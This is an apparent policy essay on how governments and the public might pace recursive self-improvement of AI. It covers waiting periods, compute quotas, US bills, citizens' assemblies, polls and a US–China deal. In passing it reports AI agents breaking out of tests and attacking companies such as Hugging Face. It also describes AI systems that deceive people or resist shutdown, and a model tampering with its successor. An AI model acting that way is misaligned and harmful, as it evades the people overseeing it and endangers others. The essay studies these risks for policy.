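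The more drastic proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. One of its options is a waiting period of about nine months during which a company could not use a new model for any AI research and development. The public would probably get most models before the company's own researchers did, and a model with aims of its own would have to wait much longer for a chance to tamper with its successor. The group also hopes that people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion could accept the rule, because it would do little harm if they were right.

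Another option is to limit how companies use their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The obvious way to cheat would be to label capability research as safety research. To discourage this, the group would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so a company that cheated would give competitors the research it had paid for. Raising the share for outside customers to 100% would amount to a pause, which the group offers as a stopgap that the government could impose with little preparation.

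Its preferred long-term system is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might set the limit at about 1% a month. To reach this figure, the group supposes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation might cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It acknowledges that the limit is enormous. By comparison, the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Legislators seem unlikely to vote publicly for a 1% monthly risk of human disempowerment, even if the alternative were worse. The estimates behind the limit are also guesses, and reasonable assessors could put them many times higher or lower.

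The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is more cautious about slowing AI development. It finds good evidence that AI is taking over more of AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. IFP therefore proposes that the government identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to serving customers or to making further automation safer.

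Most of IFP's 23 recommendations prepare for that point. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which currently receives $15 million, according to a June document from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). IFP also wants Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, protect whistleblowers, and tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It chose measures that would be useful even if the feared acceleration never came, and that would not create a regulator likely to be misused. IFP worries that without preparation, a frightened public might push through crude measures, such as a ban on new data centers.

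The two groups differ mainly over what the government should do before it is sure that limits are needed. The AI Futures authors would all start with moderate limits now, partly to learn how to run stricter ones, though they disagree about whether aggressive limits are already worthwhile. IFP would first build the means to impose limits, then use them if a threshold is crossed. IFP's approach avoids slowing useful work unnecessarily, but it requires somebody to notice in time that the threshold has been crossed, and the government to be ready to act within weeks.

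### The law in force

As of early December 2026, no American law limits RSI, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do apply to models that never leave the company. Ball points out that both cover catastrophic risks "resulting from internal use" and refer to loss of control. Large developers must document how they assess these risks and what, if anything, they do to reduce them. SB 53 also requires them to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

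Neither law specifies which safeguards a developer must adopt, and Ball notes that neither lets the state check in advance that a company is following its plan. A developer that intended to automate all its research could comply by describing the risks and then proceeding. thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote one document for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separately, which suggests that a company can treat the legal filing as a formality and make its real decisions elsewhere.

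The European Union has stronger powers, but it is unclear whether they cover work inside a laboratory. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). But Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which AI agents broke out and attacked other companies (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

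But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes agents breaking into a real company's servers. The Act's preamble also says that models posing systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. These may test whether the exemption applies. A model that stays inside the company and helps design its successor, without attacking anyone, would be a harder case for the Commission because it looks much more like ordinary research before a product launch.

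### What Washington has proposed

The Trump administration's answer is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with the president in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused largely on internal and external safety audits, although it allows for later regulation. The White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors. Auditors might well examine automated research, but the accord gives nobody the power to limit it.

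The FRONTIER Act, one of several bills Congress can choose from, began as part of a wider draft by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan's July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers a developer's internal use of a model but does not restrict that use. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

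*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this revision with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a company releases an advanced model, so it would not cover models that a company never intends to release.

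The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would regulate developers' internal work the most. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before they are deployed internally or externally. CAISI could require companies to respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft does not itself impose such a ban or set a rate of growth, so the main decision would pass from the company to the agency.

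Two other bills bear on self-improvement. One from Rep. George Whitesides, described in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, would have CAISI track how well AI systems conduct AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could ask companies that have testing agreements with the government how much work AI completes without human review. The bill would produce the kind of information IFP wants but set no limits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

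Of these bills, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government control the pace of RSI while development continued. None of them includes Amodei's fixed waiting period, though CAISI could perhaps impose something similar under the SAFE AI Act.

None of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, so states would still have a say. Ball's own draft statute would have overridden state rules for developers, because he argued that a patchwork of them burdens interstate commerce and especially hurts startups. He would have left states free to regulate how people use AI. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The choice matters for RSI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which could regulate much of American frontier AI development by itself.

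### Capture by the industry

The companies that a law would restrain also know the most about the subject and can afford the most lobbyists. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft required outside assessors but let them certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have needed to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model. The court would have had to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from failing to block the model. The draft also overrode state laws on frontier AI. Hashim did credit it with good security provisions and some ways to handle the risks of automated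 research.

Six weeks later, Amodei called for nearly the reverse in his essay. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, likes the essay but doesn't believe Anthropic will lobby for its proposals. As a test, he suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and asking the company whether it would support the bill. Amodei says he intends to make passing his principles one of his top priorities, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said the company would revise the draft's language on state laws. Bullock's test is fair, and the new Congress could run it in January.

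Even if lawmakers are sincere, companies could capture the regulator. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so reviewing models case by case could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for prior approval, where a company may be able to persuade an assessor that a model is safe. It is much less of a problem for a waiting period, because checking that 90 days have passed requires no judgment about safety.

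The lobbying has not clearly worked so far. The three main proposals avoid the features of the leaked draft that drew the most criticism. But none of them has passed, and a stalled strong bill benefits a company that dislikes regulation as much as a weak law would.

### Slow legislatures

In June, Amodei compared politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and Congress's recent record on AI bills supports him. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse when this Congress ends, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

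The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation, but the president may not be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities at 259 or more seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so a bill that Trump opposed would need support from dozens of Republicans.

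Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, it might come too late. Most of it would take effect 18 months after it was signed. If Trump signed it in July 2027, the limits on capability growth would begin in January 2029, just after the date by which Jack Clark thinks a model will more likely than not have fully trained its successor.

Congress can move faster when it wants to. The draft behind the FRONTIER Act became a bill in seven weeks, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, and lawmakers could bring a simple waiting period into force just as soon, since it needs less administration than a licensing system. Lau and colleagues also expect that states may act before Congress does. The better reply to the objection, though, is that a legislature only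 has to pass one law that lets somebody else make each decision at the speed of AI research. The real danger is that it takes too long to pass that law.

### Abuse by the executive

Giving an agency the power to stop a training run also gives that power to the president who controls the agency. A president could delay a company that had criticized the government, or approve one owned by a friend. In August, Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand and her colleagues accused the administration of responding haphazardly to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and using opaque standards to judge their risks (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The signers are the president's political opponents, but Hashim also describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch" and thinks this explains why the company's draft bill relied so heavily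 on the courts.

These complaints arose while review was officially voluntary, so the lack of a statute does not protect companies from a vindictive government. A well-written law could reduce the danger by limiting what officials may consider and letting companies appeal. Amodei's June proposal would confine the blocking power to the four risks he names and add safeguards against political favoritism. If a court must approve every order before it takes effect, a model may finish its work before the hearing. An order that takes effect at once, but lapses unless a judge confirms it within days, would be harder to abuse and still useful in an emergency.

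How easily a government could abuse a national law depends on the law's design. AI Futures Project concedes that its preferred risk cap is especially vulnerable to a malicious government, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A requirement to reserve a minimum share of computing power for customers is harder to abuse, because it applies equally to every frontier company and an official who took a bribe to overlook a violation would be easier to catch. The same is true of a waiting period with a fixed length. Some of that protection is lost if an agency can extend the wait for one company's model alone, so a law that allows extensions should make them apply to every company.

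A president can also abuse the power by refusing to use it. Under SAFE, a Commerce Secretary who thought the risks were exaggerated could never use the emergency authority and could appoint people to CAISI who would set lenient limits. A statutory waiting period would be harder to neglect, though the government would still have to enforce it.

### People without a vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If an American company lost control of a self-improving system, or used one to gain overwhelming power, the other 96% would bear the consequences without having elected the legislators who permitted the system.

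Foreigners and American voters share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes. An American law that prevented a global catastrophe would protect people in Nairobi as well as Ohio, even if Congress passed it only to protect Americans. Their interests overlap less on power, because some American voters might welcome a permanent American lead that most foreigners would have reason to fear. Amodei's program combines domestic limits with three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Congress can reasonably want both, but people in the countries it intends to keep behind have no reason to regard it as their representative.

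A national law also applies only within one country. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. The United States could therefore require a few waits of 60 to 90 days without losing its lead, but longer delays would probably need China's agreement.

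Other governments can use their own laws to protect their citizens, as the EU does by setting conditions for selling AI in Europe. Such laws give a government some influence over companies that want customers in its market, but very little over a model that an American company keeps in an American data center and uses only to build its next model.

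## The case for asking the public directly

Most of the bills before Congress assume that companies will build self-improving AI, and set conditions on how they do it. Some critics think this skips the more basic question of whether people want such systems at all. Lazar and Pascal (2024), a philosopher and a former Biden adviser, make the fullest version of this argument in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, which Harvard's Ash Center republished as *AGI and Democracy*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median person, and they want "a democratic greenlight, not just guardrails". The public would first decide whether anyone should build AGI, and only then how to make it safe.

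Lazar and Pascal deny that AGI is inevitable, and cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. They also think AGI would threaten self-government even if it did what people asked. They expect it to govern better than officials do, which would give governments a strong incentive to let it enforce rules, then choose which problems to tackle, and eventually set society's priorities.

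The best reason to think ordinary lawmaking is not enough is that a decision to permit recursive self-improvement (RSI) might be impossible to reverse. A new legislature can normally repeal what an old one passed. But if RSI produced systems that nobody could control, or a government that no longer depended on its citizens, no later election could take the permission back. Some countries already require a direct vote before they change how they are governed. Ireland and Australia, for example, cannot amend their constitutions without a referendum. The comparison with constitutional change works best for full RSI. A law that let AI do more of the coding for two years under human direction would be much closer to ordinary regulation, and a national vote on it would be excessive.

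Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, makes a related argument in The Intrinsic Perspective (2026). He borrows Thomas Paine's principle that every generation must be as free to act for itself as earlier ones were, and argues that superintelligence would deprive today's children of that freedom. He wants American voters and their elected representatives to take control from the companies immediately. Because he includes representatives, his essay supports fast legislation at least as much as a direct vote.

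Journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) made this argument in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a reply to Amodei, who had just written that AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely argued that any such process would start by deciding whether to build the technology. He asked whether any country's public would allow recursive self-improvement if a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum" let it choose. He also noted that Amodei had described joint oversight by democratic governments as "the work of years" while expecting that extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as next year. On that timetable, the public would get its say too late. Five days later, Amodei proposed a statutory waiting period but still did not suggest asking the public whether companies should build such systems.

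The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. By the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right. Companies may currently proceed unless somebody stops them, but under the statement the ban would stay in place if the public were evenly divided.

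The statement does not define "strong" buy-in or specify which public must give it. A government that wanted to lift the ban could commission a favorably worded survey and declare the condition met. The ban would also apply only to superintelligence, so a company could automate much of its research before it needed public consent.

### Four ways to ask

A national referendum would be hard to hold in the United States because the Constitution does not provide for one. Congress could probably arrange only an advisory vote. California is more promising, since its voters can pass laws themselves and several leading developers are based there. An initiative's sponsors write the law, the state attorney general writes the ballot title and summary, and any registered voter may vote on it. The result is binding, and legislators cannot amend the law without the voters' consent unless the initiative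 allows it.

The wording of the ballot question would matter a great deal. In 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union by 52% to 48%, and Parliament then argued for more than three years about what leaving meant. "Should AI be allowed to improve itself?" would be even vaguer, because writers define self-improvement so differently. A better question would name a specific act, such as letting a model train its successor without a person approving the training run.

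A citizens' assembly gives a smaller group much more time. The organisers select perhaps 100 or 150 members to resemble the population. Whoever convenes the assembly normally sets the question, and usually remains free to ignore the answer. The 150 members of France's climate convention met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post advocating such panels, says more than 60% have now been implemented, though the count depends on how one treats proposals that the government weakened. Ireland used a referendum to give an assembly's recommendation binding force. In 2017, 99 citizens chosen by lot recommended liberalising the abortion law, and voters approved the change the next year.

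In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve two-year terms and choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. Candidates could come from developers, research organisations or petitions with 100,000 signatures. Companies could refuse to adopt any of the three, but would then be ineligible for federal contracts that required one. The same method could work for recursive self-improvement, with the council choosing among different waiting periods or levels of human review. But Frazier would have experts from government and industry prepare the members' training materials, which would give companies considerable influence over a decision about their own research.

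A deliberative poll measures how informed discussion changes people's opinions. The organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Comparing their answers with those of a control group that did not deliberate helps show whether the discussion caused the change. The organisers write the questions, and the result has no legal force unless a government or company has promised to follow it.

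Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and judge principles for Claude. The same year, OpenAI launched *Democratic inputs to AI*, a grant program that paid outside teams to develop ways of consulting the public on how AI systems should behave. OpenAI said at the start that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones et al., 2023) describes one pilot connected with the program. Lovely dismisses such projects as little more than market research, because a company asks people how they would adjust the product and never whether it should exist.

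### Consultation and control

Lazar and Pascal warn that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", since whoever accepts the inputs still sets the agenda. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to measure the difference. Their Democracy Levels run from 0 to 5 according to how much power an organisation has handed over. Applied to Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, they would work roughly like this:

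| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company picks 14 days |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A panel suggests 90 days, and the company does as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a decision that applies by default | The 90 days apply unless the company vetoes them under a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The 90 days apply, and the company has no veto |
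| 4 | Starts automatically and binds | A new panel meets whenever a model passes a set threshold |
| 5 | Controls the process itself | Public bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise somewhere between levels 0 and 1. Anthropic edited the public's principles before training a research model on them, and used one clause in a released model. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's public forums on AI at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual social media posts, but its members are not a representative sample of any population. The level measures only how much power a company has given away, so the quality of the process needs a separate assessment.

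The scale also applies to governments. An advisory referendum that Congress could ignore would be at level 1 no matter how many people voted, while a California initiative would reach at least level 3.

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing over a decision is stronger when the decision burdens outsiders, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. RSI clearly meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third if even a modest part of what people fear about it is true. They also warn against moving up the levels too quickly, because a company or government could bind itself to the conclusions of a badly informed panel.

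### What Americans tell pollsters

Lovely believes that no public would vote for this technology. The polls support the weaker claim that most Americans want AI to slow down and want proof of safety first. The size of the majority depends heavily on the question asked.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls. In mid-September 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and 55% chose to slow down or stop. About a week later, Quinnipiac University offered 1,202 adults a similar choice, and 77% chose slowing or stopping. Quinnipiac's version had companies slowing or stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes caution sound temporary and reasonable. That wording probably explains most of the 22-point gap, though opinion may have moved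 a little during the week.

Questions about superintelligence show the same pattern. In a late September survey by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. The same month, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, and 68% supported pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). But when Politico asked 2,064 adults whether to pause development, 48% said yes, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know (The Blaze, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026).

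The choice of alternatives may matter even more than the description. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which 1,007 likely voters made a series of forced choices. They chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but mandatory safety standards over an outright ban by 66% to 21%. Whoever drafted a referendum could therefore strongly influence its result, since a choice between a ban and the status quo would probably produce a ban, while adding strict standards as an option would probably produce standards.

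Of these polls, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) came closest to addressing RSI. The pollsters surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and described "superhuman AI" partly by its ability to improve itself and design better AI systems. When asked to rate several reasons for and against developing it, 64% of respondents considered "systems improving beyond human intervention" a good reason not to. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

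Nobody asked these people whether a company may let a model build its successor. Many would presumably say no, but a legislator could not work out from an answer about full recursive self-improvement what to do about a model that writes most of the code while people choose the experiments.

### Whom people want to decide

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which both Democrats and Republicans said the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. The poll was sponsored by a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had fought, and comparing the public with billionaires makes the public look good.

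In the same poll, AI came last among 13 issues that voters cared about. The November midterm exit poll gives a different impression, but people can consider an issue important and still rank it below twelve others. The low ranking gives some support to the case for a separate vote. If most people choose their representatives for other reasons, those representatives learn little from an election about what the public wants on RSI.

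When pollsters offer a longer list of decision-makers, people mostly choose somebody other than the public. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, international scientific organisations ranked first when respondents were asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI. National regulators were a close second, followed by independent scientific organisations and then the companies. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Multinational and public-private partnerships together drew more than half of the substantive answers. Respondents could not choose a public vote or a citizens' assembly, so the survey does not measure support for either.

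Many people have no settled view about which institutions should regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but when asked whether Washington or the states should take the lead, 33% were not sure. These results fit a two-step arrangement better than constant referendums. The public could decide whether to allow full RSI and on what broad conditions, then leave experts or regulators to judge particular models.

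### Deliberation on AI so far

No published exercise appears to have put RSI itself to a deliberating public. Exercises on AI have covered products that people use or systems that make decisions about them. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discuss Colorado's consumer AI law, which covers algorithms used in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare. Separate control groups had 273 and 67 people (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). An earlier forum that the lab ran with Meta asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about the future of chatbots (Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*). These projects show that ordinary people in several countries will spend time discussing AI policy, but not what they would think about a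 model that trains its successor.

Deliberation can change people's minds on other subjects. In NORC's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform*, support for online voter registration rose from 45% to 65% after Americans discussed it across party lines, and support for automatic registration rose from 48% to 56%. Shifts of this size could turn a minority into a majority on RSI, but their direction is much harder to predict. Frightened participants might give more weight to faster cures after hearing from medical researchers, while indifferent ones might be alarmed to learn how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

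### Do people know enough?

Some evidence suggests that learning more about AI would not make voters less cautious, which weakens the objection that most of them do not understand how AI companies train models. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey scored respondents on their knowledge of what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 75% saw systems improving beyond human intervention as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. Low scorers were also the most willing to let technology companies decide.

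That result is weaker than it looks because the scoring partly produces it. Respondents gained points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so the high scorers were bound to include many people who already had reasons to worry. Workers in AI and machine learning, who presumably also know the subject but whose jobs depend on the technology, were much keener on it, with 52% supporting unrestricted development.

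A better reply to the objection is that different decisions need different knowledge. People don't need to know how reinforcement learning works to judge whether a possible cure for cancer justifies a given risk of losing control of AI. They do need an honest estimate of that risk, and experts disagree widely about it. An assembly could at least hear the disagreement and question both sides, whereas a referendum campaign would reduce it to advertisements. Assembly members would be poorly placed to decide which networks a particular model may access, but nobody seriously proposes that they should.

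Shifting answers are a more serious problem for polls and referendums than for assemblies. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban a local data center if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards. These results are consistent, because the second group had a better option. Support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% under eight wordings. Support for regulation falls further when questions mention China. In March 2026 the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which worried them more, the risk of light regulation or the risk that strict rules might let countries like China take the lead. Light regulation was the greater worry for 43% and strict rules for 33%, while 23% were not sure. An assembly can consider such trade-offs together and write its own options, if its organisers let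 it.

### Time and borders

Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be very slow, but think investment in better methods could speed them up. Advocates of panels chosen by lot add that an existing panel can reconvene quickly. Participants can complete a deliberative poll in a weekend once the preparation is done, so one could fit into a possible 90-day waiting period. But France's climate convention took about nine months, and the initial briefing for Frazier's council would alone take all 90 days. A newly formed assembly could not rule on each new model, but it could decide in advance what is allowed, and a trained panel could meet again if a model crossed a threshold.

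Like an act of Congress, even a perfectly informed American vote would leave out the rest of the world. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) therefore proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, has set out five models for a global assembly on AI, including one that would review AI summits and scientific reports. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make such deliberation part of international AI governance.

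If a global assembly had 100 seats and matched the world's population, about four members would be American and about 35 would come from China and India. That would be a far better sample of the people at risk than any national electorate. But with so few American members, the American government, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading companies, would have little reason to accept a result it disliked. Members from authoritarian countries might also not feel free to disagree with their own governments. The assembly could publish its answer without anyone's permission, but it would need governments to make the companies obey.

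## The case for an international decision

A government that limits self-improving AI at home still leaves its citizens exposed to systems that developers build abroad. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked over the internet and could have reached a target in any country as easily. IFP says that American companies lead China's by only about eight months, and that a foreign government could erase this lead by stealing a model's weights. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability may be falling at least tenfold a year, so developers elsewhere will eventually be able to build whatever American law forbids.

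Competition makes each government reluctant to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a standard problem from game theory to the companies, and the problem fits countries too. Suppose two countries would both rather slow down together than race each other, but each would do best by racing while the other slowed down, and worst by slowing down alone. Racing is then the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had slowed down together.

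How well this describes the United States and China depends on what their leaders believe. A government that expects to lose control of its own systems gains nothing by racing alone, and mainly needs reassurance that its rival sees the same danger. A government that thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous will slow down only if it can detect cheating by its rival. Trump seems closer to the second view. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

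### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces the text. The signers wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

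By that evening the letter had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signers included Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to an early count that thezvi cites. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, but senior researchers clearly signed in larger proportions than their colleagues.

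The 2026 letter asked only for the ability to slow down, whereas a 2023 open letter had asked developers to stop work on frontier models for six months, as Gizmodo recalls. The 2026 letter left open whether anyone should use that ability, so people who disagree about the danger could sign the same text. Dean Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, signed although he does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he thinks the world must coordinate a slowdown to survive.

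Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, finds the wording too soft. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or an above 90% chance of destroying civilization. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.

The letter also leaves out who would decide to slow down. The same tools for measuring automated research could serve a treaty organization, a president acting alone, or a group of companies that wanted to hold back a competitor.

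### Four designs

The American and Chinese governments could make an agreement between themselves. Neither has published a draft, but IFP suggests they could begin by jointly writing guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and discussing which methods of checking compliance each could accept. The guidelines could borrow the risk thresholds and required levels of human oversight that IFP proposes for American developers. Companies from both countries have already signed the same voluntary safety commitments, at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

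*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes Amodei's proposal to start with the democracies. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones only after that. Throughout, the democracies would restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it could not overtake them. Anthropic argues in an essay on the year 2028 that staying ahead matters because the leading countries in AI can shape the rules that govern it.

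*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a deal with China. The group presents it as a story that runs to 2040, but AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
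2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centers.
3. They move nearly all of these chips into licensed data centers that both countries can inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it at the same time and by the same amount for both.

Existing companies would still train and sell models below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s the two governments would hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the most brilliant people, and use systems at that level, under heavy guard, to work out how to make smarter ones safe. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A therefore lets AI do AI research, but limits how capable the resulting systems may become and puts the research where both governments can watch it.

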